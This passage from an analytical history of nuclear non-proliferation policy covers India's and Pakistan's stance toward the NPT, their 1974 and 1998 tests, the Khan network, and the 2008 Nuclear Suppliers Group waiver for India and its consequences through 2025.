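Indian officials were more calculating in private. M. A. Husain, another of India's negotiators, wrote in April 1968 that it would be hard to justify including nuclear disarmament in a treaty about the spread of weapons. He advised the government to keep arguing for it anyway, because the argument justified the decision not to sign. He also warned against stressing the Chinese threat, because the nuclear powers might respond by offering more assurances and the Indian public might demand a bomb.

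Nine days later P. N. Haksar, who had succeeded Jha as the prime minister's secretary, turned this advice into orders in *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Haksar, 1968). He told the delegates to vote for any amendment that strengthened disarmament and then to explain that it did not go far enough, adding that "it is safe to predict that they will not". He also told them not to mention Pakistan.

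IDSA concludes that India had settled on refusal before the superpowers finished their joint draft, and that its idealism was a cover for national interest. The papers clearly show that by April 1968 no likely amendment would have changed India's mind, but they are weaker evidence for IDSA's other claims. Husain wrote a month after the joint draft reached Geneva, and the clauses India disliked had been in circulation since August 1967, so India could have decided early because it had read the terms and objected to them.

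Haksar's paper also treats inequality as a serious objection, and he was writing a top-secret paper for colleagues, with no foreign audience to impress. He began from India's interests, but one of those was avoiding another division between countries, and he recalled that India had refused to sign the peace treaty with Japan because it was unequal. He thought nuclear weapons "neither necessary nor desirable" for India. Refusing to sign kept open an option that India had not yet decided to use, but he insisted that this was not the whole reason for refusing.

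### The 1974 explosion and the suppliers' response

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a plutonium device under the desert at Pokhran, in Rajasthan, and called the explosion peaceful. The plutonium came from the Canadian reactor, which used American heavy water, and India had promised both suppliers to use their help only for peaceful purposes. India maintained that it had kept that promise. But Husain had told his government six years earlier that the distinction between peaceful and military explosives was scientifically untenable, and Raja Ramanna, who led the project, said in 1997 that the device was a bomb.

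India had not broken the NPT, since it was not a party, so the exporters had to set stricter rules themselves. In 1975 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and Canada began meeting in London, and they became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They needed a new body partly because France, a major exporter, had not joined the treaty and took no part in the Zangger Committee. Their guidelines, which the IAEA published in 1978, required buyers to rule out any nuclear explosive, peaceful or not, and urged restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology.

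Under these guidelines, an outsider could still buy a reactor if it accepted inspection of that reactor, even if its other plants remained closed to inspectors. In April 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme, the group met in Warsaw and made full-scope safeguards a condition of new supplies to any state other than the five nuclear-weapon states. Iraq, whose cheating prompted the change, was a treaty member. The treaty's non-nuclear-weapon members already had to accept full-scope safeguards, so the new condition mainly affected India, Pakistan and Israel.

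The loss of foreign help set back India's nuclear power programme long before 1992. Canada stopped helping with the second reactor at India's Rajasthan plant, which began operating only in 1981, about eight years after the first. At Tarapur, near Bombay, the United States had built two reactors and agreed to supply their fuel until 1993. Congress passed a law in 1978 that required full-scope safeguards for such exports, and the American shipments soon ended. France took over in 1982, China supplied fuel in 1995 and Russia did so in 2001. Russia justified its sale as a safety measure, but most other members of the suppliers' group disputed that justification.

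The larger loss was the plants that India never built. In the 1980s its planners aimed for 10,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, but the country reached less than 3,000. In 2008 nuclear power supplied about 3 per cent of its electricity, and a uranium shortage held its reactors to roughly half of their potential output. Exclusion was only part of the cause. India was also slow to open new mines and short of money, and it took years to perfect the small reactors it designed. But imports could have relieved the fuel shortage, and they did after India's 2005–2008 agreement with the United States and the resulting waiver.

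India's weapons programme continued despite the country's exclusion from nuclear trade, using plants that no inspector visited. Exclusion forced India to divide scarce uranium between bombs and electricity, and pushed Indian engineers to make equipment they could not buy. By the 1990s, India had less to gain from joining the treaty than it might have had in 1970, because it had already gone through much of the difficulty of doing without foreign help.

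### Pakistan's conditional refusal

Pakistan voted for the treaty in 1968 but then declined to sign because India had declined. It did not strongly object to the two classes of states. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, then foreign minister, had said in 1965 that if India built the bomb, Pakistanis would eat grass or leaves, or even go hungry, to get one of their own.

The war of December 1971 turned that remark into policy. India's army helped East Pakistan break away as Bangladesh, and Pakistan lost more than half of its population. Its formal alliance with the United States did not prevent this loss. In January 1972 Bhutto, now president, gathered his leading scientists at Multan and set them to work on a bomb, more than two years before India's explosion at Pokhran. Pakistan's programme therefore began as an answer to India's conventional superiority, and the Indian device made it more urgent.

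Alongside this secret work, Pakistan publicly proposed a nuclear-weapon-free zone in South Asia in 1974, joint accession to the NPT and mutual inspections in 1979, and a regional test ban in 1987. India rejected all of these proposals because none would have bound China. Pakistan's leaders could expect that answer, so they risked little by making the offers. The offers may still have been partly sincere, since Pakistan would have gained a lot if India had disarmed too. Pakistan had a smaller army and economy than India, so it had more use for a bomb if India had none, but also more to fear if both countries raced to build them.

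American law treated the two countries unevenly. Congress passed three main measures.

| Measure | What triggered it | How presidents applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Symington Amendment, 1976 | Trade in enrichment equipment by a state without full-scope safeguards | President Carter cut aid to Pakistan in April 1979; Congress allowed a waiver in 1981 |
| Glenn Amendment, 1977, tightened in 1994 | Trade in reprocessing equipment, or a nuclear explosion by any state outside the recognised five | It did not reach back to India's 1974 explosion; President Clinton applied it to both states in 1998 |
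| Pressler Amendment, 1985 | A president's failure to certify each year that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device | Presidents Reagan and Bush certified this until 1989; aid stopped in October 1990 |

The rule on explosions applied only to later tests, so India, which had already exploded a device, escaped the penalties. Pakistan lost its aid because it was importing centrifuge parts. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States needed Pakistan as a route for weapons to the Afghan resistance, and in 1981 it agreed on an aid package for Pakistan of $3.2 billion over six years.

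The Pressler Amendment let aid continue as long as the president was willing to sign a certificate, although it appeared to tighten the rules. The signatures became harder to defend after 1987, when the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan confirmed to an Indian journalist that Pakistan had the bomb. President George H. W. Bush signed once more in 1989, the year Soviet troops completed their withdrawal from Afghanistan in February, and refused in 1990. Indians noticed that the United States had set aside its objection to Pakistan's programme during the war, and Pakistanis noticed that it revived the objection when the war ended.

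### The Khan network

Khan had learned about centrifuges while working for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company. He returned to Pakistan in late 1975 with designs and a list of suppliers, and his laboratory at Kahuta was producing highly enriched uranium by the mid-1980s. He then used the same contacts to sell centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and his network also supplied Libya with a weapon design.

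Each of these customers belonged to the NPT when it began dealing with him. The network offered Iran and Libya a way to secretly acquire what they had publicly promised to forgo. Pakistan had made no such promise. The treaty requires its parties to export nuclear equipment only under safeguards, but a state outside the treaty can sell to members without breaching it. Khan's case is therefore a stronger argument for universal membership than the outsiders' own arsenals are, because those arsenals threaten mainly the outsiders' rivals, while their exports can undermine promises between countries on other continents.

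Treaty members shared the blame because their weak export controls let Khan get most of what he needed. He bought from firms in the Netherlands, Germany and Switzerland, and his partners later had parts made in Malaysia and shipped them through Dubai.

In October 2003, German and Italian authorities stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its programme that December. In February 2004, Khan confessed on Pakistani television and said he had acted alone, a claim he later retracted. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the day after the confession. How much Pakistan's army knew remains in dispute, but shipments on this scale, some of them apparently on Pakistani military aircraft, are hard to imagine without help from some officers. In April 2004, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every UN member, including Pakistan, which never joined the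 NPT, to control exports of such equipment and keep it from private groups.

### The tests of May 1998

By 1990 India and Pakistan could probably each have assembled a bomb quickly, but neither admitted to having one. India's prime minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, prepared a test in late 1995 and called it off after American satellites detected the work. A coalition led by the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) took office in March 1998, and the new prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, approved the tests within weeks.

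India announced three explosions on 11 May, one of them thermonuclear, and two smaller ones on 13 May. Seismologists abroad doubted that the thermonuclear device had worked as designed. Washington pressed Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, not to test, while his own public pressed him to respond. Pakistan tested on 28 and 30 May and told the Security Council that it had been left with no choice.

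On 6 June the Council condemned both countries and urged them to join the NPT and the test ban "without delay and without conditions", according to the United Nations' *Resolution 1172 (1998) Unanimously Adopted* (1998). It also told them to stop developing nuclear weapons and not to deploy any, a passage summarised in *UN Security Council's request on India and Pakistan to stop nuclear-weapon tests*. In the preamble, reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *South Asia Nuclear Crisis* (1998), the Council described a challenge to efforts to strengthen the non-proliferation regime. It recalled that neither country could have the status of a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. The Council imposed no sanctions, and the five states leading the condemnation all had the weapons they were telling India and Pakistan to give up.

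Individual governments did impose penalties. The White House and the Japanese government both announced measures against India on 13 May, according to a document collection from the JIIA, a Japanese research institute. The United States ended most aid, arms sales and government credit, and opposed loans from international lenders. Japan, then a major donor to both countries, froze new loans and most grants.

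The United States first eased the sanctions that hurt Americans. In July 1998 Congress exempted credit for food exports, because wheat farmers feared losing sales to Pakistan. In November Clinton lifted several restrictions on finance for both countries. His successor, George W. Bush, waived the remaining test sanctions on 22 September 2001, after about forty months, when he wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan following the attacks on New York and Washington. India's large economy kept growing under the sanctions, while Pakistan, which depended on foreign lenders, came close to default.

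Meanwhile the American deputy secretary of state, Strobe Talbott, was negotiating with Jaswant Singh, Vajpayee's adviser and later his foreign minister. In his memoir, whose first chapter Brookings (2016) published online, Talbott traces the tests to long-festering differences between the two countries. He wanted India to sign the test ban, stop making fissile material for weapons, limit its missiles and tighten its export controls. India improved its export controls and kept to a voluntary moratorium on tests, but signed neither the test ban nor the NPT.

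### Jaswant Singh's "nuclear apartheid"

That autumn, Singh (1998) put India's case to American readers in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, arguing that India's security lay either in global disarmament or in "equal and legitimate security for all". The nuclear powers had ruled out disarmament. In 1995 they had made the NPT permanent and, in his view, their own arsenals with it. The 1996 test ban treaty threatened to close India's nuclear option, since it could not enter into force without India's ratification.

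Singh also argued that Europe, the Americas, Japan, South Korea and Australasia were protected by their own nuclear weapons or an ally's, and China by its own, which left out only Africa and southern Asia. This was the "apartheid" in his title. It is his best point, because many of the governments that told India to do without nuclear weapons were relying on American ones. He asked why deterrence should work in the West but not in India.

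Nye defends the treaty by arguing that the danger lies in the number of arsenals, whoever owns them. That answers the suggestion of prejudice, but it gives the Indian government no reason to bear the extra risk itself. Singh's reply also has a difficulty. If equal security means a right to nuclear weapons, Bangladesh and Nigeria have that right too, and he did not propose to arm them. If India's claim rests on its position between two nuclear-armed neighbours, it is an argument from special danger that has little to do with equality.

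Singh wrote that India could have lived with an unused option if the 1995 extension of the treaty had not legitimised nuclear weapons. But by most accounts, Rajiv Gandhi had ordered scientists to build deliverable weapons in 1989, so the extension may help to explain why India declared its arsenal but not why it had one.

Singh's calls for disarmament were probably sincere. He supported a convention to eliminate nuclear weapons, offered agreements not to use them first and promised to join talks on fissile material. India could do all of this without sacrificing anything, since it could keep its bombs until everyone else gave theirs up. The five nuclear-weapon states describe their own position in roughly the same way. Trivedi had asked the nuclear powers to accept the same restrictions as everyone else, but Singh also asked the world to recognise that India was now a nuclear power. Under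 the heading "Join the Club", he declared that nuclear-weapon status was an objective reality and not "a status for others to grant". In May 2000 he told India's parliament that its policies were consistent with the provisions of the NPT that apply to nuclear-weapon states.

Some Indians objected at the time. A critique in Himal Southasian pointed out that India had officially called nuclear deterrence "abhorrent". It dismissed the idea of an "anti-imperialist" bomb and argued that India was safer in early 1998 than a decade before, because its relations with China, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka had improved.

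### Security, status or domestic politics

Pakistan's bomb is easily explained as a response to India's. It is harder to explain India's as a response to China's, because India waited ten years after China's 1964 test to explode a device and another 24 to test again. The American political scientist Scott Sagan made this objection in "Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?" (1996), which compares explanations based on security, domestic politics and norms. He noted that India began no crash programme after China's test. A small circle of scientists and advisers around Indira Gandhi made the 1974 decision to explode the device, with little involvement from the armed forces, when strikes and inflation had weakened her government. The explosion temporarily made her more popular.

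George Perkovich, an American scholar of nuclear policy, reached a similar view in *India's Nuclear Bomb* (1999). He gave most weight to ambitious scientists and to politicians who wanted India to count as a major power. The same politicians wanted India to be morally better than the existing nuclear powers, and they had to feed a poor country. These conflicting aims help to explain why India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and then did not test again until 1998.

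A defender of the security explanation can answer part of this criticism. Jha believed in 1967 that both superpowers would resist a Chinese nuclear attack on India, and India signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union in 1971. India could wait while that protection seemed likely. But the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and China was helping Pakistan with missiles and nuclear technology. India therefore had better reasons to want a deterrent in the 1990s than the critic in Himal allowed, though these reasons do not show that it needed to test one in May 1998.

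Electoral politics explains the timing of India's tests better than the decision to test. The BJP had promised in its manifesto to reconsider India's nuclear policy, and its coalition was fragile. Singh denied an electoral motive, arguing that a single small device would have been enough to please voters. Governments of other parties had built the arsenal and come close to testing it. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* describes a new consensus among Indian leaders that the weapons were essential to security, and a strong public desire for recognition. It suggests that another government might well have tested eventually.

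The treaty's inequality seems to have mattered less to India's refusal to join than Indian governments claimed, though more than the archival study suggests. Indonesia and Egypt also objected to the two classes of states, but they joined. Unlike them, India had a nuclear-armed enemy, no reliable ally and the means to build a bomb. After China's first nuclear test in 1964, India would probably have refused even an equal treaty if China stayed out. Pakistan hardly objected to the treaty on principle, but it stayed out for as long as India did.

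The treaty's inequality had its strongest effect later, through status. By reserving nuclear-weapon status for the five states that had tested before 1967, the treaty made the bomb a mark of rank, and by the time India tested, the same five also held the permanent seats on the Security Council. An Indian politician could present a test as a claim to equal standing with them, which would have been harder if the rules had treated all arsenals as equally temporary. The cutoff date also created a practical problem after India's 1974 test, and a larger one after 1998, because India could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state. In Resolution 1172, the Security Council asked India to accept that lower rank and dismantle its weapons, and no major Indian party has been willing to do either.

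## The 2008 Nuclear Suppliers Group waiver for India and its consequences

Seven years after the Security Council told India to stop developing nuclear weapons, the United States offered to reopen nuclear trade with it. The offer led the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) to grant a waiver on 6 September 2008 that allowed its 45 member governments to sell India reactors and fuel, although India does not accept full-scope safeguards. India gained the main material benefit of treaty membership without the lower status that non-nuclear-weapon members accept in return.

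### Three years of negotiation

*Joint Statement by President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh* (Bush and Singh, 2005), issued in Washington on 18 July 2005, announced the plan. Bush said he would ask Congress to change American law and press other suppliers to adjust the international rules. Singh promised to separate India's civilian nuclear plants from its military ones, put the civilian plants under IAEA safeguards and sign an Additional Protocol for them. India would also continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, work for a treaty ending the production of fissile material for weapons, follow the NSG's export guidelines and refuse to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to states that lacked it.

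The two leaders described India as "a responsible state with advanced nuclear technology", a category that does not exist in the NPT. The phrase let Washington treat India much like a nuclear-weapon state without calling it one. The next day Nicholas Burns, a senior American diplomat, correctly denied that his government was recognising India as a nuclear-weapon state. Ten days later, according to the Arms Control Association, Singh assured India's parliament that nothing in the statement limited its weapons programme, which was also true.

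The United States wanted India as a strategic partner, largely because of China's growing power, and American companies hoped to sell reactors. India wanted uranium and an end to its isolation. The plan took more than three years to carry out because it needed the consent of Congress, the IAEA's Board of Governors and every member of the NSG.

| Date | Step | What it settled |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2005 | Joint statement | The exchange in outline |
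| March 2006 | India's separation plan | 14 of 22 power reactors would be civilian |
| 18 December 2006 | Hyde Act | The president could waive parts of American export law, on seven conditions |
| 27 July 2007 | Text of the US–India agreement announced | Terms of trade, including consent to reprocess American fuel in a new safeguarded plant |
| 1 August 2008 | IAEA Board approves India's safeguards agreement | Inspection of the plants that India declares |
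| 21–22 August 2008 | First NSG meeting on the American draft | No decision |
| 4–6 September 2008 | Second NSG meeting | The waiver |
| 8 October 2008 | Bush signs the law approving the agreement | Congress consents, by 298 votes to 117 and 86 to 13 |
| 6 December 2008 | US–India agreement enters into force | American trade becomes possible |

India agreed to place 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards, counting reactors it was still building. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, six of the 14 were already covered, including two Russian units under construction at Kudankulam. The agreement therefore added eight Indian-built reactors, which India placed under safeguards in stages up to 2014. Another eight power reactors stayed outside, along with the fast breeder reactors, the enrichment plants, nearly all the reprocessing plants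 and the research reactors that had made plutonium for bombs.

India chose which of its nuclear plants to classify as civilian. It kept some plants off the civilian list only because they stood inside a larger site of strategic importance, and the reactors it classified as military continued to supply electricity to the public grid. Micheál Martin, Ireland's foreign minister, told his parliament that the deal would cover "all future civilian reactors", which is accurate only because India decides whether each future reactor will be civilian.

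Critics also feared that India might remove reactors from inspection under its safeguards agreement, whose preamble allows "corrective measures" if foreign fuel supplies are interrupted. The head of India's Atomic Energy Commission described these measures only as "unspecified sovereign actions". Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, answered that the agreement's specific clauses on termination override the preamble's general language. Under those clauses, India cannot simply withdraw a plant once it has listed it for inspection.

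The left-wing parties that kept Singh's government in office withdrew their support over the deal in July 2008, and the government narrowly survived a confidence vote on 22 July. The BJP, which had ordered the 1998 tests, also opposed the deal. Indian opponents thought it gave Washington too much influence over India. Many critics abroad had a different objection, that it demanded too little of India.

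### What the waiver contains and what it omits

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008), the version of the waiver that the IAEA circulated to its members, states in its second paragraph that the governments "have taken note of steps that India has voluntarily taken". It lists seven steps, which largely repeat India's promises of July 2005: the separation plan, the safeguards agreement, the Additional Protocol, restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, an export control system, adherence to the group's guidelines, and the test moratorium and a readiness to negotiate on fissile material. The wording is weak because "taken note" and "voluntarily" record India's policies without making them obligations to the group.

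The third paragraph sets aside guideline 4(a), the full-scope safeguards condition of 1992, and two related provisions on safety supplies and contracts that predate the rule. Governments may now send India items on the group's "trigger list", meaning nuclear material, reactors and other equipment whose export requires safeguards. The goods must be for peaceful purposes and for civilian plants under IAEA inspection. The waiver similarly relaxes the guidelines for dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses.

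This permission is "based on" India's commitments but "without prejudice to national positions thereon". A government that thinks trade must stop if India breaks a commitment can cite the first phrase, while India, or a supplier that wants to keep selling, can cite the second.

Under the waiver, governments must tell one another at each annual meeting which trigger-list transfers to India they have approved, but they are only invited to share information about their own agreements with India. They do not need the group's consent before a sale, and they are not required to review periodically whether India is keeping its promises. The group's chair consults India about changes to the guidelines, but India has no vote on them. India has therefore promised to follow rules that other governments write, an inequality similar to the one it refused to accept in the NPT.

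The waiver omits several conditions that the group had discussed. It does not require India to sign the test ban treaty or stop making material for bombs. It also does not forbid the sale of enrichment and reprocessing technology, though such sales remain subject to the group's existing guidelines, which call for restraint. Trade does not end automatically if India tests a weapon. Any member government that thinks "circumstances have arisen which require consultations" can call a meeting, and the members then act under paragraph 16 of the guidelines, which lets them agree to cut off supplies.

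Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group can collectively end nuclear trade with India only by consensus, so a single government could block the decision, as the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* points out. Before the September 2008 waiver, the same rule allowed any member to keep the ban on that trade in place.

American law is stricter than the waiver. If India tested a nuclear weapon, the United States would have to end its nuclear exports to India unless the president intervened and Congress let the president's decision stand. *Frequently Asked Questions about India, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Next Steps* (Squassoni 2008) describes this difference as a handicap for American companies, because their foreign competitors could keep selling. Congress tried to close the gap by making it American policy to seek to have other suppliers stop their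 exports too, but it could not bind France or Russia.

### How six governments gave way

The draft the United States brought to Vienna in August 2008 was weaker than its first version, from 2006. Under the earlier text, an exporter had to be satisfied that India "continues to fully meet" its commitments. The new draft called only for members to stay in contact and consult. New Zealand's disarmament minister, Phil Goff, said governments proposed about 50 amendments (Scoop, *US-India civil nuclear agreement*, 2008).

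Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the opposition. They wanted the group to suspend the waiver if India tested a weapon, and to ban exports of enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water production technology. They also pressed for a reference to the test ban treaty, which the United States, having not ratified the treaty itself, resisted.

The Netherlands, one of the six, proposed the solution. The Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2008), a letter from the Dutch foreign minister to his parliament, says he told India after the August meeting that a political statement would help. He suggested that it cover export controls, peaceful use, testing and the fissile material treaty. India's foreign minister issued a statement on 5 September, the second day of the next meeting. At the request of the Netherlands,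 with Norway's support, the group then explicitly tied its decision to that statement.

*Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee* (Mukherjee, 2008) promised that India would remain committed to "a voluntary, unilateral moratorium on nuclear testing" and would not be a source of sensitive technology. The objectors had asked for a condition, but the Congressional Research Service found no new commitment in the text. The day before the statement, a spokesman for the governing Congress party had said that India was ready to test "not once, not twice but a hundred times" if its national interest required it.

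Even so, the statement changed the negotiations by giving reluctant governments something to show at home. Srivastava (2008), in *NSG Waiver for India*, reports that seven countries still held out at the end of the first day, and that by the early hours of the last day the main remaining dispute was over whether trade should end automatically if India tested a nuclear weapon. Srivastava names Austria and Ireland as the countries that resisted longest, while the Arms Control Association adds New Zealand. China reportedly encouraged the holdouts behind the scenes. Bush telephoned President Hu Jintao, and the Chinese delegation stayed away from the final session, which allowed the others to reach consensus without China's open support.

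The American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, had been telephoning governments throughout. One diplomat told Reuters afterwards that many delegations felt the Americans had pressed them into the decision. In The Irish Times' *Higgins accuses Government of 'rolling over' on Indian nuclear deal*, Martin said Ireland had accepted the waiver "reluctantly" after it became clear that a very large majority wanted it, including several countries that normally sided with Ireland. The European Union could not take a common position because Britain and France had supported the deal from the start.

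Each of the six had a veto, so formally their votes counted for as much as America's. But a government that used its veto alone would have damaged its relations with both Washington and Delhi, while all countries would have shared any benefit to the non-proliferation rules. Equal voting gave the small states time and a few changes of wording, but it did not protect them from the consequences of using a veto.

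The governments left Vienna with different accounts of what they had agreed. New Zealand declared that it expected the waiver to "become null and void" if India tested, and Ireland and Japan made similar statements. The Dutch minister told his parliament that the Netherlands and most other members would end cooperation if India broke its promise. *Statement by Minister of External Affairs Mr. Pranab Mukherjee* (2008) called the result a "clean waiver". On the text alone, India had the stronger case, because the objectors' expectations bind only the objectors.

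### Partial inclusion or a reward for staying out

Supporters of the waiver argued that earlier policy towards India had failed. Exclusion from nuclear trade had not stopped India's weapons programme, and Srivastava calls repeated requests for India to join the NPT a dead end. The waiver at least put eight more reactors under inspection, and it gave India a reason to put new ones on the civilian side, because only safeguarded plants could receive foreign fuel. Srivastava expected safeguards to eventually cover about 90 per cent of Indian facilities.

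Even Goff, an opponent of the waiver, acknowledged in Scoop's *Nuclear Suppliers Group approves Indian exemption* (2008) that inspecting India's civilian industry was an advantage and that India had not spread weapons technology to others.

The gain in export control probably mattered more than the gain in inspections. Abdul Qadeer Khan's sales had shown how much damage a supplier outside the treaty can do, and India has now aligned its export rules with the NSG's. Inspectors at an Indian power station can confirm that its plutonium does not go into bombs, but India has other plants that make plutonium for bombs. India's Additional Protocol mainly requires it to report its nuclear exports and lacks most of the standard provisions. Some of the improvement in export control came before the waiver, since India passed its main export control law in 2005.

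Critics objected that the waiver devalued other states' promises. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) argued that it raised India to the level of a nuclear-weapon state without binding it to any of the corresponding obligations. In August 2008 Goff told the American ambassador that other countries had given up nuclear programmes and joined the treaty, so a concession to India raised the prospect of a double standard, according to the ambassador's leaked report in Scoop's *Cablegate*. The waiver let India buy reactors while keeping its bombs, whereas South Africa had gained that access by destroying its bombs and opening all its nuclear material to inspection.

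| | Non-nuclear-weapon state | India since 2008 | Nuclear-weapon state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Forbidden | Not forbidden, as India never joined | Not forbidden |
| Safeguards | On all peaceful nuclear material | On plants that India declares civilian | Voluntary offers |
| Foreign reactors and fuel | Available | Available for safeguarded plants | Available |
| Duty to negotiate on disarmament | Yes, Article VI | None under the treaty | Yes, Article VI |
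| Say in the NSG's rules | A veto, if it belongs to the group | Consultation only | A veto, since all five belong |

WILPF also called the waiver illegal, which is less convincing. The treaty requires exporters to insist on safeguards for what they sell, and the waiver keeps that requirement. Resolution 1172 encouraged governments to prevent exports that could help India's weapons programme, but did not oblige them to. The charge that the waiver breaches Article I, which bans helping non-nuclear-weapon states to get the bomb, is more serious. The treaty classes India as one of those states, and imported fuel could free India's own uranium for weapons. Whether such indirect help counts as assistance is disputed, and the American president certified to Congress that the agreement was consistent with the article. The waiver conflicts most clearly with the 1995 political commitment on full-scope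 safeguards, which NSG members had made to all the treaty's other parties, most of which took no part in the Vienna decision.

The waiver seems a poor model for members considering leaving the treaty. India had never promised to forgo the bomb, had waited 34 years, and was a country of a billion people whose friendship the United States wanted. No state has left the treaty in the hope of similar terms. The waiver is more likely to have made members less willing to accept further duties. A government that already allows inspection of all its material can reasonably ask why it should also sign an Additional Protocol when an outsider got reactors with fewer obligations. The Non-Aligned Movement has cited the waiver in roughly this way. However, this grievance is hard to separate from older ones, and many states have still adopted the protocol since 2008.

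### Fuel, reactors and bombs since 2008

India secured uranium soon after the waiver. The French company AREVA supplied 300 tonnes under a contract of December 2008, and Russia and Kazakhstan signed supply deals within months. Canada, which had supplied the reactor that produced the plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear explosion, agreed in 2010 to sell uranium to India again and began deliveries in 2015. Australia and Japan at first indicated they would keep their own bans, but Australia signed an agreement with India in 2014 and Japan signed one in 2016. A separate note to the Japanese agreement recorded Japan's view that it could end cooperation if India conducted a nuclear test.

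With this fuel and more from new domestic mines, India's reactors went from about half of their potential output in 2008 to about four-fifths a few years later, which was the waiver's clearest material success.

In September 2008 India told the United States that it intended to buy American plants with a capacity of at least 10,000 megawatts, and it later chose two sites for them. France was to build up to six units at Jaitapur on the west coast. By the end of 2025 construction had not begun on any American or French reactor. India's nuclear capacity had roughly doubled since 2008, from about 4,100 to 8,800 megawatts, but nearly all the growth came from Indian designs and from two Russian units at Kudankulam, agreed on in 1988. Russia was building four more there. Nuclear power still supplied only about 3 per cent of India's electricity.

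India's own liability law was a large part of the reason. In most countries, only the company operating a nuclear plant pays for an accident. The law India's parliament passed in August 2010 let the operator recover money from a supplier whose defective equipment had contributed to the accident. Indians remembered the 1984 gas leak from an American-owned chemical plant at Bhopal, which killed thousands and for which many thought the company had paid far too little. American, French and Russian suppliers all objected to the law. The high price of the French and American designs was another reason, and Westinghouse, the main American bidder, went into bankruptcy in 2017.

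In December 2025, seventeen years after the waiver, parliament replaced the law with the SHANTI Act. An operator can now claim against a supplier only if their contract allows it or if someone caused the damage intentionally. This removes the foreign companies' main legal objection. The act also ends the state's monopoly on running nuclear power stations. Large reactors take so long to plan and build that the act's effect will not be clear before the 2030s.

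Importing fuel for the safeguarded power stations could leave more Indian uranium for the plants that inspectors do not visit, which raised fears that the waiver would help India make more bombs. But weapons production used little of India's uranium, and the shortage before 2008 had hurt electricity generation far more. Dhruva, India's main reactor for producing weapons plutonium, needs a few tens of tonnes a year, while the power reactors need several hundred. India also closed its older plutonium reactor, CIRUS, at the end of 2010, as it had promised.

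Published estimates of India's arsenal rose from 60 or 70 warheads in 2008 to about 180 in early 2025, or about seven a year. The Dhruva reactor and the plutonium India already had could roughly support that pace. To build up much faster, India would have to run some of its unsafeguarded power reactors to produce weapons-grade plutonium. Running them this way uses up uranium quickly, so uranium imports made the option more practical. There is no public evidence that India has done this, but without inspectors it is hard to be sure.

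The governments that objected to the waiver in 2008 later won a restriction they had sought on sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology. The waiver had left these sales subject to guidelines that the group was already rewriting, and the expectation of stricter guidelines had helped the United States persuade other governments to drop their demand for a ban. Rice had also promised a leading congressman, Howard Berman, that Washington would give the stricter guidelines its highest priority. In June 2011 the group agreed that a buyer of such technology must, among other things, be a party to the NPT in good standing. The rule excludes India without naming it, although India had understood the 2005 promise of "full" cooperation to include this technology.

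### Pakistan's claim to equal treatment

Pakistan asked for the same terms. At the IAEA, it had expressed strong reservations about India's safeguards agreement but let the Board approve the text by consensus, perhaps because it hoped to use the agreement as a precedent. The United States refused to offer Pakistan a similar deal, citing the Khan network. The objection was serious, but it also suited the United States, because Pakistan offered neither a market like India's nor help in balancing China.

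China supplied reactors to Pakistan without a waiver. It had built one at Chashma, in Punjab, under a contract from the early 1990s and was working on a second when it joined the NSG in 2004. In 2010 it emerged that China would supply two more. China argued that the group's exemption for older contracts applied because a 2003 agreement with Pakistan covered them. Other members doubted this because China had not mentioned the extra reactors when it joined. They could not stop the sale, and after the 2008 waiver for India they could not easily call full-scope safeguards an unbreakable principle. China later built two much larger reactors near Karachi, and work on a fifth unit at Chashma began at the end of 2024. All the completed plants are under IAEA safeguards.

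Between 2008 and 2025 Pakistan started up five Chinese-built power reactors although it had no waiver, while India, which had one, started up no imported reactor that it had ordered after 2008. For Pakistan, a determined supplier that would lend the money mattered more than the group's permission.

Pakistan also responded in the Conference on Disarmament, a body of 65 states in Geneva that works by consensus. In May 2009 the conference agreed on a programme that included negotiations on ending the production of fissile material for weapons. Pakistan joined that consensus but then blocked the programme from being carried out, and has prevented negotiations ever since. Its diplomats argue that the waiver lets India save its own uranium for bombs, so a ban on new production would lock in an Indian advantage. They want a treaty that also covers existing stocks.

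The waiver strengthened this argument but did not create it. Pakistan had raised the question of existing stocks in the 1990s, and it was expanding its plutonium production at Khushab before the NSG met in Vienna. Even without the waiver, it would probably have resisted a ban on production while India was ahead. As long as Pakistan prevents negotiations, India can promise to support them without giving anything up, so this commitment, one of the seven on which the waiver is based, has never been tested.

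### A named exception or criteria for any outsider

The waiver let India buy from the group's members but did not make it a member. The United States announced in November 2010 that it supported full Indian membership, and the following year it circulated a paper on how the group could admit India. The group treats NPT membership as one of several factors to consider when admitting a government. The paper suggested either rewriting these factors to describe India's situation or pointing out that a candidate need not meet all of them.

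India applied to join the group in May 2016, and Pakistan followed about a week later. The group met in Seoul that June and admitted neither. China insisted that the group agree on criteria for all states outside the treaty before considering particular applicants. Ireland, Austria and New Zealand also wanted general criteria because they were worried about the treaty, while China was also protecting Pakistan's claim. Indian officials suspected that the demand to settle criteria first was really a refusal to admit India.

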